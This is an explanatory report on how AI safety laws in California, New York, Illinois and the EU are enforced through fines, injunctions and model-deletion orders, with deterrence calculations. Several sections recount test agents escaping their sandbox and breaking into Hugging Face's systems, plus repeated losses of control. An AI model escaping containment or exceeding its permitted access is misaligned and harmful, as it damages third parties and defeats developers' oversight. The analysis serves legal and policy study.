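# Enforcing AI safety law: fines, injunctions and model deletion

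## The laws, the enforcers and the three remedies

AI safety laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to plan for disasters, publish the plan and keep to it. California enacted the first American one in September 2025, New York's governor signed another that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 and a code of practice for general-purpose models cover many of the same obligations. When a company breaks such a law, an enforcer (a public body such as a state attorney general or the European Commission) can seek broadly three remedies: a fine, an order that changes how the company behaves, or an order to destroy a model. Which remedies an enforcer can get depends on the law it invokes.

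### What the laws require

Few companies fall under these laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion), according to the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer is "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

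The main extra duty is to write and publish a safety framework. This document describes how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, how it guards the models against theft and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company then has to follow its framework, so the state enforces a standard that the company wrote. A vague framework is hard to enforce because it contains few promises specific enough to break. The company may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

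The frameworks cover catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about that risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also must not misstate how well they follow their frameworks. A statement does not violate these rules if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

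Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow: it includes, for instance, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but excludes many alarming events that hurt nobody.

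Other jurisdictions have settled on similar duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. But the details differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as going significantly further than California and New York. It does not take effect until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

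### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost control of AI agents it was testing. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, over many steps. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking, so it switched off some of the usual safeguards and ran them in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, reports that about 1,200 agents were in the test and 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's later lawsuit.

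Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. By Perez's account, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat had passed, as cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In all these accounts, Hugging Face had stopped the attack before OpenAI stepped in.

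The public broadcaster KQED says in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report any of this, because the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is arguable. The act treats a model's deception of its own developer as an incident in some circumstances, and it exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, which is a different behavior. Even so, an enforcer relying on the deception clause would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

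The complaint alleges that, since the July attack, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### From breach to sanction

A case starts with a suspicion, which the enforcer may get from the developer's own incident report, an employee, an auditor, a journalist or a victim. Here the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

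The enforcer then investigates, trying to preserve and obtain evidence. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The letter told the company to preserve all its materials on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A subpoena goes further because it is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued one on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation that month and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

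A subpoena does not guarantee useful answers. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of responding to a subpoena with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state still has to prove its allegations, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

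After the investigation, the enforcer brings a lawsuit or, if the law lets it, decides the matter itself. An American attorney general who wants a penalty under one of the state safety laws has to persuade a judge. The European Commission can find a breach and impose a fine itself, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

Private parties can do little to enforce the state safety laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly bar private lawsuits, and that California's lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties but allows employees to sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Private parties can do more under older, more general statutes. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Their filing,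 the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order but no money. California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the same statute and the state's nuisance law on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure.

If the enforcer wins, the judge chooses a remedy that the law allows. Sometimes a judge issues a preliminary injunction earlier, which applies while the case continues. The two sides can also settle, and the terms may then become a court order. The losing side can appeal, and a higher court may suspend the order until it has ruled. If the company defies the order, the court can hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow until it complies.

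### What each remedy does

A fine penalizes a company for what it has already done. Under AI safety laws, it is usually a civil penalty, which the company pays to the state without being convicted of a crime. Paying it does not change the company's model, staff or habits, and the company has a financial reason to change them only if it expects future fines to cost more than the change would. A related remedy, disgorgement of profits, makes the company hand over what it earned through the violation. The amount depends on those earnings, whereas a statute usually caps a civil penalty.

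An injunction is a court order that requires a company to do something or stop doing it. After an incident like the one in July, a court might require constant monitoring of test agents, or forbid certain tests until an outside expert has approved the setup. If a court finds a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the public at large, it can issue an abatement order, which requires the responsible party to remove the danger.

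The most drastic injunction against an AI developer would be a halt order, which would require it to stop using, releasing or developing a model. Officials can sometimes issue halt orders without going to court first, but the state AI laws give them little basis for doing so. Perez finds that these laws impose duties to report, assess and disclose, but give no power to interrupt a running system. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

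A deletion order destroys a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model produces good outputs. SB 53 defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". In practice the weights are computer files that hold most of what the company paid for when it trained the model, so losing them can cost far more than a fine.

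But model weights are easy to copy. Anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. A developer may hold copies on many servers and in backups. Some developers publish their weights, and they cannot retrieve the downloaded copies even if ordered to. Someone may also have made derivative models by training the original further, merging it with another model or training a new model to imitate its outputs. These can keep many of the original's abilities after every copy of the original is deleted.

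Deleting a model also differs from locking it away. OpenAI reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the most capable model in the July attack, an internal prototype, and cut off researchers' access to it. The weights still exist after such a step, and whoever holds the key can restore the model, which a deletion order would prevent.

The remedies would have affected OpenAI quite differently after July. A fine would have cost it money but left it free to run the next test in the same way. An injunction could have set the conditions for that test. Deletion would have removed the prototype, but the company would have kept the people, data and methods it needed to train another.

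### What gives a remedy force

A remedy's effect on a developer depends partly on how much the developer loses from it compared with what it gains from the breach. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company with enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer.

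Even a very large penalty will deter a developer less if it expects to escape detection or win in court. The expected penalty from a fine is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack, and the state's complaint accuses it of withholding details about the full set of incidents. This suggests that the chance of having to pay may be low for failures inside a laboratory.

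Speed matters most when the danger is still present. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. California sued four months after the disclosure, and a court would still have to grant a remedy.

Finally, an order has to be practicable, meaning that someone can carry it out and the enforcer can check that they did. This is a particular problem for software. Perez points out that many actors share control over AI agents, so stopping the agents at one point may leave them running elsewhere. Deletion has the same problem whenever there is a copy that nobody has listed.

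Doing well on one of these tests does not make up for failing another. A billion-dollar fine has little effect if no court will impose it, and an immediate order to delete a model has little effect if thousands of people have already downloaded it. The question is whether a fine, an injunction or a deletion order, alone or in combination, can be large, certain, fast and practicable enough to change what a frontier developer does.

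## What each AI safety law lets an enforcer demand

The penalty clauses of the three American laws let an enforcer seek only money, not an order to halt or delete a model. California's legislature had included both orders in drafts of an earlier bill, SB 1047, and New York's had given its attorney general the right to seek an injunction, but the current laws contain neither power. Only the European Union's AI Act combines large fines with a power to restrict or recall a model.

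### California's SB 53

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a document the act requires, makes a misleading statement the act forbids, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

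The law requires reports as well as the framework. According to the text archived by AGORA, a developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The state can seek a penalty if any of these is missing or deficient.

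Smaller developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident owes nothing under that section.

The section also leaves open what counts as one violation. If a company promises in its framework to monitor its test agents around the clock and then fails to do so for 90 days, a judge would have to decide whether it committed one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 90, with a maximum of $90 million. The maximum per violation does not increase for companies that have broken the law before.

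SB 53's injunction clause protects employees. The relevant section of the Labor Code, in FindLaw's copy, covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer silences or punishes one of them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act, that person can ask a court for an injunction. The court has to grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, and an employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. Once the employee has shown that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

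SB 53 lets a safety employee seek a fast court order against retaliation, but it has no comparable clause that lets the attorney general seek an order changing how a company tests or runs its models.

### The orders in SB 1047

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a more demanding bill than SB 53, which he wrote later. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the version history in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the remedies changed considerably.

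The California Legislature's draft of 5 June 2024 let a court order a developer to delete a model and its weights, but only in response to death or bodily harm, harm to property, theft, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A separate clause let the court order a full shutdown without that condition, so for violations from 2026 onward, a judge could have shut down a model over a breach that had not yet hurt anyone. For earlier violations, the court could not order deletion and could order a shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat.

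The same draft capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. The percentages had previously applied to the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labor, so the June amendment probably lowered the maximum fines.

A second draft from that summer, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, combined the orders to modify, fully shut down or delete a model in one clause. The orders also covered any derivative models the developer controlled, which the deletion clause in the June draft had not mentioned. But all three orders, including the shutdown, now required harm or an imminent threat, while the fine did not.

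The California Legislature then removed the three named orders. In the bill it passed at the end of August, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the attorney general could seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" (declaratory relief is a court's ruling on what the law requires, without an order to do anything). The bill also moved the requirement of harm or an imminent threat from injunctions to the training-cost fine.

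Under the summer draft, a company that broke the act without hurting anyone or creating an imminent threat would have risked a fine but no injunction. The bill as passed would have exposed it to an injunction, but not to a training-cost fine.

A judge could probably still have halted a model under the final wording. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and an injunction enforcing that prohibition would have kept the model off the market. The bill also required each developer to write down when it would carry out a full shutdown and to follow its own protocol, so the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce that protocol. It is more doubtful that a judge could have ordered deletion, because no duty in the final bill required a developer to delete anything. The judge would have had to find that power in general words such as "any other relief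 that the court deems appropriate".

The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". A shutdown would not have applied to copies that other people had already downloaded.

The bill's fines would have been far larger than those in SB 53. It covered a model trained from scratch only if the computing power had cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fine would have exceeded $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion training run, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a court could have held affiliated companies liable if the developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability.

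Some supporters valued the injunction mainly as a last resort to back up the duty to publish. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator TheZvi argued that the bill mainly added transparency to existing law. Outsiders could examine a company's safety plan and test results, criticize them, and press for an injunction if the situation became dire enough. A participant in an online discussion of the guide said that in the simplest case, a company that published no safety plan would be breaking the act, and the state could go to court before anyone was harmed.

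### Why California settled for less

The case for strong remedies was based on distrust of voluntary promises. In its 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks. The committee presented the bill as a way to strengthen those obligations.

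Critics thought the evidence of danger was too weak to justify regulation and feared that premature safeguards would stifle innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom took a position between the bill's supporters and critics when he vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis *SB 53*, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". But he objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

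Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. The new bill dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. In July the committee proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they had kept that ability and to undergo annual audits from 2030. The bill did not yet specify the size of the penalty.

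By September, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this among more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and excused misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The analysis gives no separate reason for the lower penalty.

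The AI developer Anthropic supported the narrowed bill, as did labor and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. Three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text.

One of the less conspicuous changes may have mattered more than the cap, because it removed the duty to report some incidents and, with it, any penalty for not reporting them. The July text counted a loss of control as reportable if it caused "damage to rights in money or property". The final act requires death or bodily injury. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI might well have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, depending on what damage the intrusion did.

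The two bills also punish different things. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that was too dangerous, and an order to stop using the model is a natural remedy. Most breaches of SB 53 are failures to publish, report or tell the truth. Deleting a model because its developer filed a report late would be disproportionate. But the act also covers a developer that ignores its own framework, perhaps by skipping the safeguards it promised for a dangerous model, and the maximum penalty is the same $1 million.

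Defenders of SB 53 and the laws modeled on it say that transparency suits a technology that changes so quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point because prescriptive rules cannot keep up. This is a good argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks, but it does not explain why the penalty for breaking them should be small. A legislature can leave the standard flexible and still punish serious breaches heavily. SB 53 already ties the amount to severity, so a $10 million cap would not have forced anyone to pay $10 million for a clerical error.

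### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar path. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. According to Orrick (2026), it barred developers from deploying any frontier model that was unreasonably likely to lead to critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as injunctive or declaratory relief. A court could have enforced the deployment ban with an injunction, which would have amounted to a halt order.

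These sums match SB 1047's percentages when applied to the original RAISE Act's cost threshold. The act covered models trained with more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and 10 and 30 percent of that is $10 million and $30 million. For a developer whose model cost much more to train, New York's fixed amounts would have been lower than SB 1047's penalties.

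Last-minute negotiations then replaced much of the text with California's. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the reduction as a step toward California's penalties. The New York Legislature repealed and replaced the original article, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

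*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists the same four breaches as California's section, but its penalty clause no longer includes an injunction and provides only for a civil penalty. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for any harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that California's act has no such provision. The argument may not help a developer much against a penalty, because the state can prove that a company failed to file a report or ignored its framework without showing harm.

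New York added one rule that can make it illegal to operate a model, but it depends on filing and payment rather than safety. Under the New York Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so a company with a dangerous model can complete it as easily as any other company. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose a penalty after a hearing, without suing, but the penalty is $1,000 a day. A company could operate without a filing for a year and owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share.

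Illinois copied most of this structure. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets the same maximums of $1 million and $3 million, lets only the attorney general sue for penalties, and has a similar filing rule with the same daily charge. It adds a fifth breach, failing to have an independent audit. The filing rule starts on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Nobody can therefore owe a penalty under the act for breaking a framework or missing an audit before 2028.

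OpenAI and Anthropic, which could face these fines, both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports, and it passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. Of the three state penalty clauses, only California's is in force as of December 2026.

### The European Union

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum is the same for repeat offenders.

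The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, obstructing an investigation, or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. Obstruction includes supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The requested measures can include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when setting the amount.

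The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine providers began only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. Four months after the power took effect, it is too early to expect a fine. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

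### The laws compared

The table includes the superseded versions because they contain most of the orders that the American laws now lack.

| Law | Maximum fine | Repeat offences | Injunction | Halt | Deletion | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, summer 2024 draft | 10% of the model's computing cost | 30% | After harm or with an imminent threat | Named, same condition | Named, same condition | Attorney general |
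| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | 10% of computing cost, after harm or with an imminent threat | 30%, same condition | Yes, without that condition | Not named | Not named | Attorney general |
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | No increase | Only for whistleblowers | No | No | Attorney general; employees over retaliation |
| RAISE Act, original (New York) | $10 million | $30 million | Yes | Not named | Not named | Attorney general |
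| RAISE Act, final (New York) | $1 million | $3 million | No | No | No | Attorney general |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million | $3 million | No | No | No | Attorney general |
| AI Act (EU) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No increase | Commission can request measures, backed by fines | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Not named | Commission decides without suing |

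For the enacted state laws, a "no" in the table covers only the safety law's penalty clause, and an order may still be available under another statute. The Illinois General Assembly provided explicitly that its act does not limit any remedies under existing law. An attorney general who wants to change a developer's conduct, and not only penalize it for a breach, has to use those older laws, as California's did in the suit against OpenAI.

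## When a fine changes a developer's decision

A company deciding whether to break a safety law can weigh the likely fine against what it would gain. Gary Becker published the standard version of this calculation in 1968, in an essay reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and resources in another way. On this account, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not necessarily in their motives. A company that skips a safety test to release a model sooner fits this description reasonably well.

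### The deterrence condition

For a company that cares only about its average financial result, a fine deters a violation if

p × F > G

The gain, G, is the extra money the company makes by breaking the rule instead of following it. It includes what the company saves on safety work and any revenue it earns by moving faster. F is the size of the fine. The chance that the company pays the fine is p, which covers every step from someone noticing the breach to the fine surviving an appeal. The expected penalty is p × F.

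Compared with complying, a company that violates the rule makes a certain gain G and has a probability p of paying a fine F, so its average net gain is G − pF. To make violation unprofitable on average, the fine must be more than G/p. If only one violator in ten pays, the fine must be more than ten times the gain.

Disgorgement of profits reduces the fine needed for deterrence only by the amount of the gain. If the court takes back the gain, G, as well as imposing a fine, F, a violator who loses in court gives up F + G. The fine then has to exceed G × (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of having to pay. With a one-in-ten chance, that is nine times the gain instead of ten. Disgorgement alone cannot deter a company that cares only about its average result and has any chance of escaping, because at worst the company ends up where it would have been had it complied.

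Becker concluded from this arithmetic that, if offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine transfers money and costs society almost nothing apart from collection. A statutory cap rules this policy out, because once the legislature has fixed the highest possible F, an enforcer can raise the expected penalty further only by raising p, which cannot go above 1. Even if California detected every breach of SB 53, a single $1 million penalty would not outweigh a gain of more than $1 million.

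### The caps against a developer's revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, in about 10.5 minutes. California's complaint mentions more than 80 losses of control, though most were probably not violations of SB 53. The maximum penalty for 80 violations would be $80 million, or 14 hours of revenue. The European Union's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

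The European figure would be somewhat lower in practice, because the Commission applies the percentage to the previous financial year's turnover, not the latest annual rate. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to take in about $40 billion in 2026, which would make the maximum fine in 2027 $1.2 billion. That would still equal about 11 days of 2026 revenue, because 3 percent of turnover is the same number of days for any company, whereas a fixed cap becomes a smaller share of revenue as a company grows.

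The deterrence condition compares the fine with the gain from a particular breach, so comparisons with revenue give only a sense of scale. The most tempting breach is probably an early release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, put the possible fines in the millions of dollars.

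A developer might skip required safety work to release a model a week sooner. If the company is as large as OpenAI and the new model raises its revenue by 5 percent, the model brings in an extra $2.5 billion a year, or about $48 million a week. If the model also costs nothing extra to run and the company would never recover the sales it lost by waiting, it gains about $48 million from the violation. With a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, only a fine above about $480 million would deter it.

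The table applies the same assumptions to the existing maximum fines. The last column gives the minimum chance of having to pay at which each fine would deter the early release.

| Fine | Time to earn it | Largest gain deterred if p = 0.1 | Largest gain deterred if p = 0.5 | Chance needed to deter a $48 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $100,000 | $500,000 | Impossible |
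| New York or Illinois, one later violation: $3 million | 32 minutes | $300,000 | $1.5 million | Impossible |
| SB 53, 80 violations: $80 million | 14 hours | $8 million | $40 million | 60% |
| EU AI Act: $1.5 billion | 11 days | $150 million | $750 million | 3.2% |

The assumptions overstate the gain from an early release, since running a model is expensive and some customers would have waited a week. If computing costs took half of the extra revenue, the gain would fall to $24 million and the necessary fine to $240 million. But the smallest fine, a single SB 53 penalty, would be too low under any reasonable assumptions. With a one-in-ten chance of paying, it would deter the release only if the week were worth less than $100,000. The new model could then add no more than about $5.2 million a year to the company's sales, or around 0.01% of its revenue.

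Skipping safety work often leaves a developer worse off even without a fine, because a dangerous or unreliable product can drive away users and expose the developer's own systems to attack. The caps on fines matter when safety work costs the developer more than it gets back, and the legislature wrote the law for those cases.

### One violation or a million

A law with a low cap per violation can still produce a large fine. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which California invoked against OpenAI in November, a violator owes up to $2,500 for each violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 17206*. It takes 400 violations to reach the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law does not define a violation, so the judge decides what to count, and in some cases judges have counted hundreds of thousands.

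The leading example is *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). California sued the company and its subsidiary Ethicon for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant that can cause chronic pain and may be impossible to remove. The trial judge counted every misleading set of instructions and every marketing communication as a separate violation. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* reports 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, at $1,250 each, for a total of nearly $344 million.

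Ethicon argued on appeal that the judge should have counted days instead, or used the rate at which patients needed further surgery. The appeals court disagreed, because Ethicon had aimed its material at specialists and at patients likely to want the implants, so each item gave it a separate opportunity for gain. But the court removed about $42 million in penalties for sales conversations, meals with doctors and health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what Ethicon's representatives had said. That left $302 million, 302 times the SB 53 maximum for one violation, even though the cap per violation in Ethicon's case was one four-hundredth of SB 53's.

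But courts limit how many violations they will count. In a 1979 case about a false property advertisement, a California appeals court refused to treat every copy of a newspaper as a violation. For the Los Angeles Times alone, that could have produced a penalty above $2.5 billion, which the court said would violate the constitutional right to due process. It suggested at least one violation for each publication, plus one for each person who read or responded to the advertisement. Later courts allowed a penalty for each letter in a targeted mailing, and penalties based on a percentage of the audience that a tax preparation company reached through television and newspapers. Counting every recipient is easier to justify when a company targets a false statement more precisely.

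Nobody yet knows how a judge would count the failures at an AI laboratory. For the events at OpenAI, the choice of unit could move the maximum from less than the price of a house in San Francisco to more than the largest European fine:

| What the judge counts | Number | Maximum at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control in OpenAI's reported admissions | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
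| Each Californian who relied on a misleading safety statement, if the state proved one and a million people relied on it | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The law allows the penalty in the last row, but a court is unlikely to impose it. It reaches the amount that troubled the judges in 1979, and a statement on a public website resembles a newspaper advertisement more than a leaflet for surgeons. The judge also sets the amount for each violation, and may consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how much the defendant owns. In the mesh case the judge weighed these factors and chose half the maximum, despite calling the misconduct grave and finding that it had lasted 17 years. The judge noted that the total was less than 1 percent of Johnson & Johnson's net worth of $70.4 billion. Spread over the 17 years, the final amount was about $18 million a year.

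Per-statement counting can also lead to larger penalties for deception than for dangerous conduct. A developer that deceives a million customers arguably commits a million violations, while one that quietly runs a reckless test may commit only one, although the test could be far more dangerous. An attorney general who wants a large penalty therefore has a reason to look for misleading statements about safety, even when the unsafe conduct itself is the greater concern.

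The same statute separately penalizes companies that intentionally disobey an injunction. The penalty is up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, according to Counsel Stack. OpenAI takes in $6,000 of revenue in less than four seconds. Any real pressure to obey would have to come from the court's power to punish contempt.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

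Fines are also limited by what a company owns, and a legislature cannot change that by raising the cap. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect the part of a judgment that exceeds the company's assets.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, and this limit matters most for rare disasters. For example, a developer worth $200 billion might run a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of an accident that would cost the world $2 trillion, which is an average harm of $2 billion a year. A safety measure that removed the risk for $500 million a year would clearly benefit society. But the company can lose only its $200 billion, so its own average loss is at most $200 million a year, and on purely financial grounds it should not buy the measure. The threat of a $2 trillion fine would not change this, because the company could not pay it. Smaller companies have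 even less to lose, so they have a weaker financial incentive to prevent the same accident.

The state can avoid this problem by penalizing a missing safeguard before an accident happens. If it would catch the omission half the time, a fine of more than $1 billion would make the $500 million safeguard cheaper than leaving it out, and a company worth $200 billion can pay $1 billion. This is a strong argument for fining breaches that have not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 does so, but its cap for a single breach is a thousandth of the fine this example requires. SB 1047's largest fines would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat, when a company might be unable to pay for what it had done.

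### Fines that become prices

A well-known experiment suggests that a small fine can even increase the behavior it is meant to deter. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private daycare centers in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly arrived after closing time and a teacher had to stay with their children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centers, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late, compared with a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The other four centers changed nothing.

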